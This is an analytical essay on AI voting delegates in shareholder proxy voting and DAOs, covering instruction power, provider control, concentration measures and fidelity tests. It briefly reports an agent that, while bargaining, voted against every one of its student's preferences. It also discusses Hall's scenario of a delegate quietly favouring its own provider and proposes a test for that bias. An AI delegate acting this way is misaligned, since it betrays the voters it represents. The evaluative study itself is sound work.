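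The shares that Proxy IQ helps to vote are probably worth far less than Hall's figure of $7 trillion. That figure is close to the $7.3 trillion in client assets that the report gives for JPMorgan's whole asset and wealth management business. The asset management arm oversees $4.3 trillion, of which about $1.3 trillion is in equities. Some of its mixed portfolios may hold shares too, but much of the rest is in bonds and cash, which carry no votes at annual meetings. Proxy IQ also covers only US companies.

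J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether people approve the votes. Committees of senior staff approve the guidelines each year. Some guidelines fix how JPMorgan will vote on a type of proposal unless a staff member argues for an exception. JPMorgan decides other proposals, such as those on executive pay, case by case. An employee called the proxy administrator determines whether these need to go to the portfolio managers or JPMorgan's experience with similar proposals is enough to decide the vote.

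People are therefore responsible for the votes and can depart from the rules, but the process has no separate step for approving each vote. Outside firms still vote some shares. For example, they can decide votes where JPMorgan has a conflict of interest, and they have full authority over the votes of certain index strategies.

Even when a person makes the decision, the AI can influence it by leaving things out of a summary. JPMorgan voted on 100,672 proposals worldwide in 2025 and had 31 stewardship specialists at the end of the year, or roughly 3,200 proposals per specialist. More than 1,000 investment professionals share the work, and the fixed guidelines make many votes routine. Staff also give some proposals a lot of attention, and they met Tesla four times before voting on a pay plan that could give its chief executive as much as $1 trillion. But they can't study 100,000 proposals that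 closely, so for many of them the summary may be most of what a person reads.

An investor in a JPMorgan fund can read the voting guidelines but can't change them. She can see even less of the AI's part, because JPMorgan's description of the tool names neither the model nor the people who write its instructions. The company keeps records of exceptions to its guidelines, and an evaluator should ask for a similar record of how often staff checked an AI summary against the original filing and found that it had missed something important.

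### The power of whoever writes the instructions

Hall built his own version of Proxy IQ to see what such a system might do. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, he describes giving Claude Sonnet 4 standing instructions based on ISS's principles, including holding boards accountable, protecting shareholders' rights and tying executive pay to performance. He then gave it 35 real shareholder proposals from recent years and compared its recommendations with ISS's.

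With the right instructions, the AI agreed with ISS on more than 90% of the proposals, or at least 32 of the 35. The sample is small, so a score of 32 is consistent with a true rate of agreement anywhere between about 78% and 97%. Hall also appears to have adjusted the instructions using the same proposals he scored them on, which tends to inflate the measured rate. Lee and Souther's model agreed with ISS on 75% of proposals, which suggests that agreement could be lower elsewhere.

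More importantly, agreement changed noticeably when he made small changes to the instructions, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" rather than "stakeholder accountability". He doesn't report by how much, and with 35 proposals a single changed recommendation shifts the rate by almost three percentage points. But either phrase could appear in a respectable voting policy, and few clients would expect the choice between them to affect how their shares are voted.

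This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the instructions. Suppose changing a phrase flips two of every 35 recommendations. A service that votes on 1,000 proposals would then change about 57 votes for every client who uses those instructions. The author wouldn't have to argue for any of these changes, or even know in advance which votes would be affected. A human adviser that wanted the same result would have to explain a new policy to its analysts and clients, some of whom might object.

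Hall concludes that JPMorgan can't fully escape ideology by using AI, since some of the ideology moves into the instructions. The old proxy advisers could keep some influence this way too. The financial columnist Matt Levine has wondered whether asset managers will train their voting AIs on the past recommendations of ISS and Glass Lewis. A firm that did this could truthfully say it had dropped its proxy advisers while still voting mostly as they would. The evaluator therefore needs to know where the instructions came from as well as who can edit them.

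The same sensitivity could help investors if they wrote the instructions themselves. Paul, Weiss expects AI to speed up a shift from the proxy advisers' standard policies to customised ones, according to *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* (2026). For a pension fund that knows what it wants, a page of plain instructions is a cheap way to get its own voting policy. Instructions are also much easier to inspect than a model, because anyone who has the text can read it. (People who write proposals can also sway such a system by rewording them, although Hall found this harder with his ISS imitation than with a model that had no such instructions.)

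### Weighting predicted votes by stake

Fulay and colleagues' design gives each investor a profile, which JPMorgan's process does not. The fund adds up its investors' predicted support for a proposal, weighted by their stakes, and writing out the prediction in full shows what it depends on:

support for *k* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ π(*x*ᵢ, *p*ₖ)

Here *v*ᵢ is an investor's share of the fund, *x*ᵢ is her preferences and *p*ₖ is the text of the proposal. π is the model together with its instructions, and it turns her preferences and the text into a probability.

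In the simplest version, which relies on prompting, π is the same for every investor. Fulay and colleagues state that any difference between two investors' predicted votes then comes only from their preferences. This guarantees equal treatment in one sense, but it also means that a change to π affects every investor at once.

Suppose someone has $10,000 in a $10 billion fund, which gives her a weight of one in a million. If correcting her profile changes her predicted vote from a certain no to a certain yes, the fund's total moves by 0.0001 percentage points. If a new version of the model raises every investor's estimate by 0.05, the total moves by five percentage points. To cancel this, investors who hold 5% of the fund would have to switch from a certain yes to a certain no. The investor's small influence is fair because it matches her stake, but the fund and the provider have a much larger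 influence that doesn't depend on how much of the fund they own.

The fund also decides whether to round each estimate to a yes or a no before adding them up, and Fulay and colleagues allow either method. Suppose investors with 60% of the money each have an estimated 55% chance of supporting a proposal, and the rest each have a 10% chance. Without rounding, predicted support is 37% (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10). With rounding, everyone in the first group counts as a yes and everyone else as a no, so support is 60%. A fund that casts all its votes with the majority would vote no without rounding and yes with it, even with the same investors, profiles and model.

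The table applies the three questions to this design. Fulay and colleagues describe a proposed system, so some of the answers are inferences from how it would have to work.

| Link | Who can change it? | Would the investor notice? | Could she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | The fund, which chooses the questions | She sees the questions, but not what the fund left out | Partly, by volunteering her views before a meeting |
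| Profile | The investor, and the fund that stores it | Often, from the reasons the system gives for its votes | Yes, but perhaps only for later votes |
| Standing instructions | The fund | Probably not | No |
| Model | The fund, by choosing another, and the provider, by updating it | Probably not | No |
| Host | The fund or its contractor | Probably not | No |
| Aggregation rule | The fund | Only if the fund announces it | No |

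The investor has real control, but mainly over the profile. Fulay and colleagues want her to receive real-time notice of each decision, with the reasons for it, and to be able to correct misunderstandings and update her views. That is much more than most fund investors have now. But in the cycle they describe, the system votes, explains the vote and then learns from her corrections. Unless the notice arrives while the fund can still change its vote, she can only influence the next one.

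Fulay and colleagues also hope that later versions will predict how an investor would vote if she had more time and knowledge. This might produce better votes, but it would give her less control over the profile. She can tell the system when it misreads her opinion, but she would find it much harder to show that it has misread the opinion she would have after a week of study. Whoever decides what a better-informed investor would think could then override what she says she wants. The researchers recognize this danger and describe avoiding a single "correct" preference as a key challenge for future work.

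### The provider's hold on the agent

A voter could write her own profile and instructions and still not control her delegate, because the model that applies them belongs to someone else. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall calls this the ownership problem. He compares AI with the printing press, which also made knowledge easier to get. Unlike a printed book, a model in the cloud can be altered by a company after millions of people have come to rely on it.

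The provider of a delegate's model can change it whenever it likes. The voter is unlikely to notice unless her delegate starts to behave oddly, and she can't restore the old version unless the provider still offers it. Some providers publish constitutions for their models, but Hall points out that the company writes, interprets and enforces its own constitution, and could rewrite it at any time.

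Providers have good reasons to update models, such as fixing security flaws, so the ability to alter a model is not proof of bad intent. A delegate running on a model that was never updated would keep all its mistakes. In most votes the provider probably has no stake in the outcome, so its interests don't conflict with the voter's.

Hall poses a thought experiment in which a voter tells her AI delegate to lodge a complaint against the company that makes its model. He asks whether the delegate would do what she wants or what the company would want. He doesn't report having run the test.

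An evaluator could fairly cheaply test whether a delegate favors its own provider by giving it the same complaint to file many times, with the same evidence, sometimes against the provider and sometimes against a competitor. An outright refusal would be easy to spot, but a complaint that is late or omits the strongest evidence would be much harder to detect in a single case, so people who don't know which company is the provider should compare the two sets. Shareholder voting offers a naturally occurring version of the test. A delegate that runs on Google's Gemini might have to vote on a proposal opposed by the management of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The evaluator could compare the delegate's votes at Alphabet with its votes on similar proposals at other technology companies.

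A good result would be reassuring only about the version of the model that the evaluator tested. The provider could change the model's behaviour the next day, which is why Hall wants guarantees that voters can verify, so that they don't have to trust the company.

Asset managers already have rules for conflicts of interest among people involved in voting. J.P. Morgan Asset Management lists votes on JPMorgan Chase's own stock as a possible conflict, along with votes at companies that an affiliate is advising. Its options include keeping certain employees out of the decision, following a guideline that fixes the vote in advance, and handing the vote to an independent firm. None of these would help if the same AI model did the research for both JPMorgan and the independent firm, so an evaluator should check which model each uses.

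## Measuring how concentrated the votes are

After identifying who controls each link, an evaluator needs to find out how many votes each of those actors could move. The usual measures come from economics and voting theory, and they sometimes rank the same systems in opposite orders. All of them start from *s*ᵢ, the fraction of the votes that actor *i* controls. These shares add up to 1.

An "actor" here can be an operator, a provider or a host, and the measured concentration can change depending on which is counted. Suppose three operators serve 40%, 35% and 25% of voters. If the two smaller ones run on the same model, that model's provider reaches 60% of voters, but a list of operators would not show this. The safest approach is to calculate shares separately for operators, providers and hosts, and to worry about whichever group is most concentrated.

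### The largest holders

The simplest measure adds up the shares of the *k* largest actors:

*C*ₖ = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 large DAOs and found that in 39 of them, the top ten token holders had more than half of the voting power.

Measured concentration depends heavily on whether the denominator is all delegated tokens or only the votes cast. In Uniswap, a DAO that governs a cryptocurrency exchange, owners must delegate their tokens to themselves or to someone else before anyone can vote with them. Messias, Pahari and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Blockchain Governance*, found that ten voters held 44.72% of Uniswap's delegated tokens in November 2022. But according to *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025), the largest voter alone cast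 46% of the votes in an average Uniswap ballot between September 2020 and April 2022. Both figures can be right, because a large delegate's share of the votes cast grows when other delegates don't vote.

The choice between measuring a delegate's share of all tokens and its share of the tokens used to vote matters more with AI delegates, because they can be expected to vote every time. If a service holds 10% of a DAO's tokens and a third of all tokens are used to vote, the service casts 30% of the votes. Looking only at its holdings would underestimate its share of the votes by a factor of three.

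Holdings can also mislead in the other direction. Compound is a DAO that governs a lending service. In 2022 the largest holder of its circulating tokens was Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, which said it would not vote with its customers' tokens. Holdings are also recorded by blockchain address, not by person, so someone who spreads her tokens over ten addresses looks like ten small holders. *Who to regulate?*, a working paper for the European Central Bank by Born, Gati and colleagues, tried to identify the top voters in four DAOs and failed for about a third of them.

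Even with perfect data, *C*ₖ doesn't show how the largest actors divide their total. A top-three share of 60% could mean three actors with 20% each, where none can decide everything alone, or one with 58% and two with 1% each, where the largest can.

### The fewest actors that make a majority

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of actors who together hold more than half of the votes. Messias and colleagues did a similar count for 126 Compound proposals. Reaching half of the votes cast took 2.84 voters on average and never more than five.

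Low turnout explains much of this. On average, only a third of Compound's delegated tokens voted on a proposal, so half of the votes cast equaled about 17% of delegated tokens. The two largest delegates together held 24% in November 2022.

Using data up to June 2025, Messias and Ide (2025) calculated in *Fairness in Token Delegation* that it took 13 delegates to make up half of Compound's delegated power, 16 for Uniswap, and one for ENS, a DAO that runs a naming service for blockchain addresses. They counted all delegated power, including power that nobody used, so the rise from about 3 to 13 doesn't show that Compound became four times less concentrated.

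The Nakamoto coefficient is easy to explain to voters, but it can miss large differences in how votes are distributed. It equals two whether the two largest actors hold 49% and 2% of the votes or 26% and 25%.

### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl index, which squares every share and adds up the results:

*H* = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ²

The index *H*, the sum of the squared vote shares, is the probability that two votes picked at random belong to the same actor. Its inverse, 1/*H*, is the number of actors with equal shares that would give the same *H*. If three models serve 40%, 35% and 25% of voters, then *H* = 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.345, which is equivalent to about 2.9 models with equal shares.

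*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* applies the index to votes cast in 570 DAOs between 2020 and 2024. The average was 0.322, about what three voters with equal power would produce, and the median was 0.237, about what four would produce. Typical turnout was 28 voters, so most of them had very little influence.

The same study links higher concentration to slower growth in the assets that people deposit with a DAO. It reports that a rise of one standard deviation in the index goes with weekly growth 3.9 percentage points lower. That figure seems too high, because the calculation leaves out a squared term in the study's own model. With the term included, the same rise from an average starting point goes with growth about 1.2 points lower. The direction is still plausible, because a large holder with partial control of a DAO can push through proposals that benefit it at the expense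 of the others.

The Herfindahl index does not account for the threshold for winning. If an actor's share of the votes grows from 49% to 51%, the index barely changes, but the actor can now win every majority vote alone.

### The Banzhaf index

The lawyer John Banzhaf addressed this problem in 1965 by counting how often each actor could change the result. His method lists every combination of actors large enough to win. In each one, it counts the actors who are critical, meaning that the combination would lose without them. An actor's Banzhaf index is its share of all these critical positions:

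*B*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ / Σⱼ *c*ⱼ

where *c*ᵢ is the number of winning combinations in which actor *i* is critical.

If three models have 40%, 35% and 25% of voters, any two can win together and none can win alone. Each model is critical in two of the winning pairs, and none is critical when all three agree. Each model therefore holds two of the six critical positions, so the model with 25% of voters has a third of the power, the same as the model with 40%.

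If the shares change to 55%, 30% and 15%, the largest model wins however the others vote. It is critical in every winning combination and no other model is ever critical, so it has all the power. The table also includes a case with two large models and a tiny one.

| Shares of three models | Fewest that make a majority | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal models | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
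| 40%, 35%, 25% | 2 | 0.345 | 2.9 | One third each |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 2 | 0.481 | 2.1 | One third each |
| 55%, 30%, 15% | 1 | 0.415 | 2.4 | All to the largest |

The Herfindahl index ranks the middle row as the most concentrated, but only the last row has a model that can decide every vote. That is the most important fact about these three systems, and an evaluator who reported only the index would get it wrong.

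Some DAOs already match the last row. Curve, another exchange, gives token holders the most votes and the largest payouts if they lock up their tokens for four years. Most people would rather not, so a service called Convex locks tokens on their behalf, gives them tradable tokens in exchange and keeps the voting rights. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex controls 53% of Curve's voting power. Similar services control 57% in a DAO called Angle and 65% in one called Balancer. If one of these services casts all its votes the same way, the other votes in that DAO can't change the result.

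The users of these services wanted to earn income from an asset they could sell at any time, and one company ended up with a majority of the votes as a side effect. AI delegates could concentrate votes in the same way if they come bundled with something people want more than a vote, such as an assistant that manages their investments.

### When a model's users don't vote as a bloc

The Banzhaf figures above depend on the assumption that everyone who uses a model votes the same way. This is reasonable for Convex, or for a service like Cybergov that casts a single vote with all its delegated power, but much less so for personal delegates. If profiles have any effect, the delegates of two voters with opposite views will vote in opposite ways, even if they run on the same model.

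But their delegates may still make the same mistakes. A delegate errs, in this sense, when it votes differently from how its voter would have voted. When errors are independent, large numbers make the total predictable, because the proportion of delegates that err on any one proposal stays close to the long-run average. Correlated error weakens this protection. Suppose each delegate's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two delegates have correlation *r*, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The average error of *n* delegates then has variance

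σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For independent delegates, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Comparing the two gives the number of independent delegates that would be equally reliable:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 10,000 delegates and a correlation of only 0.05, *n*ₑ is about 20. Signing up more people hardly raises *n*ₑ, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*. With a million delegates and the same correlation, it would still be about 20.

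Suppose that 10,000 delegates each err 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, the proportion that err on a given proposal would typically differ from 10% by about 0.3 percentage points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.05, it would typically differ by almost 7 points. Nearly every delegate would then be right on some proposals, while a fifth or more could be wrong on others.

The Herfindahl index also gives the chance that two randomly chosen voters share a model. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.1 between delegates on the same model and zero between delegates on different models. If everyone uses one model, a large group is equivalent to about 10 independent delegates. With three models at 40%, 35% and 25%, the index is 0.345, so the average correlation falls to 0.0345 and the group is equivalent to about 29 independent delegates.

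Using three models helps this much only if the models are unrelated. If delegates on different models have a correlation of 0.05 because their models were trained on much the same text, the group is worth only about 15 independent voters. These correlations are invented for illustration, and an evaluator would have to estimate the real ones by running many delegates on the same proposals.

A constant bias, such as a tendency to side with management, pushes every result in the same direction. Correlated errors may favour different sides on different proposals, so they partly even out over many votes. If each delegate is three percentage points too likely to vote with management, management's expected share of their votes is three points too high, however many delegates there are.

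A small bias can decide a close vote. Suppose 52% of voters support a proposal, and one model serves 40% of all voters. If the model switches the votes of 6% of its users from yes to no, support falls by 0.40 × 6 = 2.4 points to 49.6%, and the proposal fails. The delegates of the other 94% may still have voted as their users wanted.

More generally, if support exceeds one half by a margin *m*, a model that serves a share *s* of voters has to move more than *m*/*s* of its users to reverse the result. With 52% support, a model that serves 40% of voters has to move just over 5% of its users, and one that serves 15% has to move about 13%. So the smallest model in the 55–30–15 example can change a close vote, although its Banzhaf index is zero. The largest model can't easily reverse a lopsided vote. With 80% support, it would have to move more than half of its users, and they would probably notice.

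This suggests that, for personal delegates, an evaluator should put more weight on *m*/*s* than on the Banzhaf index. Using *m*/*s* requires a record of past margins, which most companies and DAOs can supply. A service with a 15% share deserves more scrutiny where votes are usually close than where nearly everything passes easily. In Compound, for instance, 89% of the votes on a proposal were in favour on average.

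### Counting voters who act alike as one

All these measures count each name on the list as a separate actor. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that voters with closely aligned interests are in effect a single actor. Its measure therefore groups voters into blocs and then calculates how evenly the tokens are spread across the blocs.

In principle, the blocs depend on how much each voter stands to gain or lose from each decision. Nobody can observe that directly, so in practice Fábrega and colleagues use voting histories. They record how every voter voted on a run of proposals, use a clustering algorithm to put voters with similar records together, and add up the tokens in each bloc. If *b*ⱼ is the share of tokens in bloc *j*, they then calculate an entropy, which is higher when the tokens are more evenly spread. They use two versions:

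Shannon entropy = −Σⱼ *b*ⱼ log₂ *b*ⱼ

min-entropy = −log₂(largest *b*ⱼ)

Min-entropy is 0 if one bloc holds all the votes, 1 if the largest bloc holds half, and 2 if it holds a quarter. Three models with 40%, 35% and 25% of voters, each voting as a separate bloc, have a min-entropy of 1.32. If the two smaller models nearly always vote the same way, they form one bloc with 60%, and min-entropy falls to 0.74. The other measures would not reflect this if the evaluator listed the two models separately.

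Fábrega and colleagues tested the measure on Uniswap, which holds a preliminary vote to build agreement on a proposal before the binding one. A good measure should find voters more aligned in the binding vote, and this one did. Average min-entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.66, equivalent to the largest bloc growing from about 58% to 63% of tokens. Token shares alone would have shown no change between the rounds. This is a fairly easy test because it checks only whether the measure moves in the expected direction.

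This measure has two limitations when applied to AI delegates. In their comparison of DAOs, Fábrega and colleagues set the algorithm to find three blocs, to match votes of yes, no and abstain. With three blocs, Shannon entropy can't exceed 1.58, however many independent factions there are. They also warn that the results don't directly support comparisons between DAOs, so the measure is better for tracking one system over time, for example before and after it introduces AI delegates.

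Voters can also agree because they want the same thing. If 95% of a DAO's members support an urgent security repair, their delegates should vote alike. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving such popular proposals less weight or leaving them out of the measurement. Even then, similar votes aren't evidence that a model caused the similarity. To determine that, an evaluator would need to know how the voters themselves would have voted.

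### How non-voters change the picture

Suppose half of a DAO's tokens don't vote, and small holders who do vote favour a proposal by two to one. Fábrega and colleagues point out that large holders with 12.6% of all tokens could then defeat it. Small holders would cast the other 37.4%, about 24.9% for and 12.5% against, and the large holders would bring the total against to 25.1%.

They treat people who don't vote as one large bloc, which they call the "inactivity whale" ("whale" is slang for a large token holder). They argue that delegation usually spreads power because it divides this bloc's tokens among several delegates with different views. Entropy therefore rises unless one delegate becomes too big.

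The argument matters for AI delegates because their defenders make a similar one, but it is strange to measure non-voters as a bloc. If 80% of tokens never vote and are counted as one bloc, min-entropy is 0.32. It is still 0.32 if all of those tokens go to one AI service that votes them together. Yet the non-voters don't vote together to pass or block anything, while the service's operator decides every vote. An evaluator should therefore calculate the entropy twice, once with non-voters and once with only the votes cast.

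Pahari and colleagues found that delegated voting power was more concentrated in practice than direct voting power. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates' share of voting power was at least five percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. The gap reached 19.5 points in Gitcoin, a DAO that funds public software. But in about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, the gap was negligible, often because few people delegated. The one exception to the pattern was 0x, where a holder can split her votes among several delegates.

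The result from Pahari and colleagues shows that the condition in Fábrega and colleagues' argument, that no delegate becomes too big, often fails when people choose their delegates freely. It doesn't quite refute the argument, because Pahari and colleagues didn't count non-voters as a bloc.

### What people did when they could delegate

According to Hall's *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, Lewis Carroll proposed something like liquid democracy in 1884. DAOs have since used it on a large scale. Hall and Miyazaki studied 18 DAOs, with more than 250,000 voters and over 1,700 proposals, and found that holders delegated about 17% of tokens on average.

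Some of their results are encouraging. Small holders were more likely to delegate than large ones, and delegates who voted regularly tended to receive more votes, so people may have chosen with some care. Hall and Miyazaki also compared changes in DAOs that introduced software to make delegating easier with changes elsewhere over the same period. They found that both delegation and overall voting increased. This is the best evidence here that making delegation easier increases the number of votes cast, although it concerns human delegates.

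Hall has disclosed ties to a16z crypto, which published the findings and belongs to a venture capital firm with a large interest in DAOs. The firm led early investment rounds in Uniswap and Compound. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) found that the firm was still one of the most powerful voters in both after delegating more than half of its voting power. These ties are a reason to seek independent confirmation of the more favourable results.

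A delegate's vote total also isn't enough to judge whom it represents. About half of the firm's delegations, for example, went to university blockchain clubs. A club that gets most of its votes from one investor might vote independently, but the investor can take the votes back. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) calls delegates "community delegates" if no single holder provides more than half of their tokens. Community delegates held about half of the votes in ENS, Gitcoin and a third DAO called Hop, but in many other DAOs nearly all the voting power belonged to delegates who mainly represented one holder. An AI service with 20% of the votes could likewise represent thousands of people or one rich client, and its operator should be able to say which.

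A delegate with many supporters may not share their views. Messias and Ide claim that token holders often delegate to people whose behaviour doesn't match their priorities. They collected discussions from 14 DAO forums, matched forum names to blockchain addresses, and used a language model to identify what each person cared about. They ended up with 15,259 posts from 391 addresses, which they sorted into five groups with interests such as finance, governance principles and new projects.

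There is little evidence for the claim. The main text describes these groups but doesn't report how often holders and their delegates are misaligned. The 391 addresses also belong to people who post on forums under recognisable names, and they probably aren't typical holders. Some of the groups seem to reflect people's DAO membership as much as their beliefs, since one centres on ENS and another on Arbitrum.

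Messias and Ide are more convincing about how misalignment could arise. Tally, a website where holders choose delegates, lets users rank them by voting power, by number of supporters or at random, but not by how well their views match the user's. Ranking by voting power puts delegates who are already powerful near the top, where they attract more votes. A marketplace that ranked AI delegates by popularity would probably have the same effect. Matching voters with delegates who share their views would be a fairly simple improvement.

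Outside DAOs, the best-known case is the German Pirate Party, which used software called LiquidFeedback to let members vote on party policy or delegate their votes. Kling and colleagues examined the software's daily records from 2010 to 2013 in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015). According to the summary in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), some members became "super-voters" with considerable power but did not fully use it to change outcomes, and often voted for proposals along with the majority.

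This is mildly reassuring, but it has more than one possible explanation. The super-voters may have held back out of a sense of responsibility, or they may have agreed with most members. Other members may have followed their lead, in which case the super-voters had more influence than the count shows. Unlike an AI delegate, a super-voter in a political party has a reputation to protect among people who know them, and a software update can't change how they vote.

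### When delegation improves decisions

*Vote Delegation and Misbehavior* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider, 2021) models a vote in which most people are well-behaved but find voting a burden, so they may abstain or delegate. A misbehaving minority always votes. Because preferences are private, people who delegate can't tell which kind of voter will receive their vote.

When few voters misbehave, delegation gives a better chance of a good outcome than ordinary voting with abstention. Delegation is riskiest at intermediate numbers, where it always fails and ordinary voting succeeds. When many voters misbehave, both fail. These results depend on voters being unable to tell good delegates from bad ones, so a public voting record could make delegation safer than it is in the model.

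Another part of the theory deals with questions that have a right answer, such as whether a software change is secure. On these questions, a group can do worse when everyone delegates to someone more competent than themselves. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently. Their majority is right about 98% of the time. If all of them delegate to one expert who is right 90% of the time, the group is right only 90% of the time.

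The loss comes from throwing away independent opinions, and it disappears if people spread their votes over enough experts. With five equally popular experts who are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time, slightly better than the original 101 people. Five AI models with the same individual accuracy would probably do worse because, like Cybergov's three models, they are unlikely to err independently.

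## Testing whether delegates follow their voters

Fidelity is how often a delegate's vote matches the vote its voter would have cast. A service with millions of users spreads influence only if its votes reflect those users' views. To test this, an evaluator needs votes that people cast themselves, because the delegate's explanations can't establish it. The evaluator also needs to know how often the delegate errs and in which direction.

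### A test with held-back votes

The evaluator asks people to vote on a set of real proposals before anyone builds their delegates, and hides these votes from the delegates and their builders. The voters then set up their delegates in the usual way, the delegates vote on the same proposals, and the evaluator counts the matches. People have to vote first because someone who has just discussed the issues with an AI may vote the way the AI led her to, and a match would then not show that her delegate follows her own views.

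A delegate's score should be compared with the score the same model gets with an empty profile. Beating a coin flip, which would match half of all yes-or-no votes, is too easy a standard. If 70% of people support a typical proposal, a delegate that always votes yes matches 70% of their votes without using any information about them. If a delegate matches 80% of its voter's votes with the voter's profile and 78% without it, nearly all of those matches come from the model's default values. Another useful test is to run the delegate with a stranger's profile, which should lower its score if the delegate is using the profile.

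Voters don't always give the same answer twice. The evaluator can measure how consistent they are by putting some of the proposals to them again a few weeks later. If their second answers match their first 90% of the time, the evaluator shouldn't expect a delegate to match their answers much more often than that.

Ten votes per person are enough to estimate a service's average fidelity if many people take part, but they give only a rough estimate for any one delegate. A delegate that matches eight of its voter's ten votes could have a true fidelity anywhere from about 49% to 94%. To compare two groups of voters, an evaluator needs about 800 votes from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of five percentage points when fidelity is around 85%. That means 80 people in each group voting on ten proposals, or more if the delegates tend to fail on the same proposals.

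### Scattered errors and leaning errors

Suppose a share *p* of voters support a proposal. Delegates wrongly vote no for a share *a* of these supporters, and wrongly vote yes for a share *b* of the opponents. The delegates' expected support is then

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

If errors are equally likely on both sides, so that *a* and *b* both equal some rate *e*, this becomes

½ + (*p* − ½)(1 − 2*e*)

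The winning margin shrinks, but the same side stays ahead as long as delegates are right more than half the time. When *a* and *b* differ, the result can change even if errors are rare. The table shows this for a proposal that 52% of voters support.

| Errors | Supporters' delegates that err | Opponents' delegates that err | Fidelity | Delegates' support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 52.0% | Passes |
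| Scattered | 38% | 38% | 62% | 50.5% | Passes |
| Leaning | 10% | 4% | 93% | 48.7% | Fails |

The delegates in the last row are far more accurate than those in the middle row, yet they reverse the outcome. They also move power to the model, since anyone who can change its lean can change which proposals pass. Scattered errors don't give anyone this ability because no one can control which votes they affect.

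Scattered errors can still change the result. With 10,000 delegates like those in the middle row, the proposal would lose by chance about one time in six, though with a million it would almost never lose. Both figures assume independent errors, which cancel out far better than correlated ones. Errors also shrink the margin, which matters when a proposal needs more than a simple majority. With 62% fidelity, a proposal that 70% of voters support would get only about 55% of the delegates' votes, short of a two-thirds requirement.

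To find a lean, the evaluator should compare the error rates on yes and no votes rather than the error counts. Suppose voters cast 600 yes votes and 400 no votes. If delegates get 60 yes votes and 40 no votes wrong, the error rate is 10% on each side, so there is no lean, and measured support falls from 60% to 58%. If they get 90 yes votes and 10 no votes wrong, fidelity is still 90%, but the error rates are 15% and 2.5%, and measured support falls to 52%.

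Sorting errors into wrong yes votes and wrong no votes can also hide a bias. A delegate that sides with management too often will wrongly vote yes on management's proposals and no on proposals from management's critics, so its errors may look random. The evaluator should therefore label each proposal by who gains from it, for instance whether a yes vote helps management, spends treasury money or agrees with a particular party.

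### Ten proposals in a Stanford class

Andrew Hall, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew describe a small test of this kind in *Training AI to Govern for Us*. They asked a class of thirty Stanford undergraduates to vote yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without telling them that their votes would later serve as a test. In class, each student talked to an AI agent about how they would vote and why. The software saved the student's answers in a file and added it to the agent's prompt, without retraining the model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

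On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes. The post compares this with the 50% expected from random voting but gives no score for an agent with an empty profile. If the students mostly agreed on several of the proposals, an agent that knew nothing about any individual student could also have scored 62%.

The post also doesn't give the number of agents it scored. Two agents had perfect scores, and the post puts the odds of this at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents voted by coin flip. Those odds fit about 22 agents; with 30, they would be about 1 in 2,500. Assuming 22 agents and independent votes, the 62% average has a margin of error of about six points either way. The true margin is probably wider because some agents were clearly better than others.

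The two students with perfect scores used different approaches. One began with a paragraph on the issues she cared about most, including labour, gender and inequality, and then answered about twenty questions. She noticed that the agent kept returning to subjects her paragraph had covered, so she asked it for ten quick questions that she would probably find hard. It moved on to gun control and healthcare, where it had no record of her views. The other student answered only a handful of questions. He told the agent to challenge his answers to see whether he could defend them, and it periodically summarised what it had learned so that he could react.

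Both students made their agents look for missing information, which is a sensible way to build a profile, but there is little evidence that it works. The average agent did better than chance, so the perfect scores should be compared with that average. If all 22 agents had a true fidelity of 62%, two or more perfect scores would occur only about 1.5% of the time. This suggests that some agents really were better, but the cause could be the students rather than the interviews, since a student with consistent views is easier to predict however the agent questions her.

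The post doesn't give scores for the methods other students tried. One student answered five questions at length, explaining which rules he wanted applied, what evidence should count and where those rules stopped applying. Another asked the agent to list its assumptions about him and predict his votes on questions it hadn't asked. The agent replied that he wanted transparency rather than restrictions. He agreed, though he had never put it that way. A third had Claude write a statement of her values based on the newsletters she followed.

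Hall, Fleming and Mayhew found that the students often didn't know what they thought. Sometimes Claude stated a principle that a student recognised as her own, and at other times it seemed to be doing the thinking for her. When a voter had no settled view, a mismatch may not mean the delegate failed. An evaluator can ask voters how sure they are of each vote and report fidelity separately for the votes they were confident about.

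The class measured fidelity only when agents voted alone. When the same agents later bargained with one another over votes, one voted against every one of its student's preferences.

### Many voters, similar opinions

Habermolt, the platform that sends a user's agent into online discussions, provides evidence from people who chose to use such a system. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

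Each agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns as free text, which the platform calls memory. The agent checks the open deliberations at intervals the user sets and joins those where it judges its memory sufficient. It writes a short opinion for the user, ranks the statements that other agents have proposed as a common position, and may propose one itself. The platform combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. If one statement beats every other head to head, it wins. Otherwise, the method compares chains of head-to-head wins. If a statement is added later, the platform places it in the middle of each earlier agent's ranking until that agent updates the ranking.

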